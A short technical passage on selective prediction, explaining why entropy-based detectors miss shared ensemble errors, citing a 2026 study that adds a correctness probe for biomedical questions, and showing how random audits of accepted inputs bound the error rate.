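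None of these detectors will detect a shared mistake on an input that looks familiar. Doing so requires information beyond how much the predictions vary. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) adds a separate probe that estimates whether a language model's answer is correct. On biomedical questions, using one model's entropy scores alone could bring the error down to 15% only by refusing nearly every question. Adding the probe made it possible to reach 15% while answering more of the questions, and in most tests it also brought the actual error closer to the target. The main exception was semantic entropy on a set of medical questions. Checking that the probe works requires labelled answers, and the probe, like a threshold, may fail on new kinds of questions.

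The record of an ensemble's errors in use is also misleading, because a person finds the right answer only for the inputs it refuses. Nobody checks the accepted inputs, where all the mistakes shared by its members occur. Someone therefore has to label a random sample of accepted inputs from time to time. If a sample of 230 contains no errors, the error rate on accepted inputs is below 1% with 90% confidence. This holds for any score the ensemble uses and any source of inputs, as long as the source stays the same.
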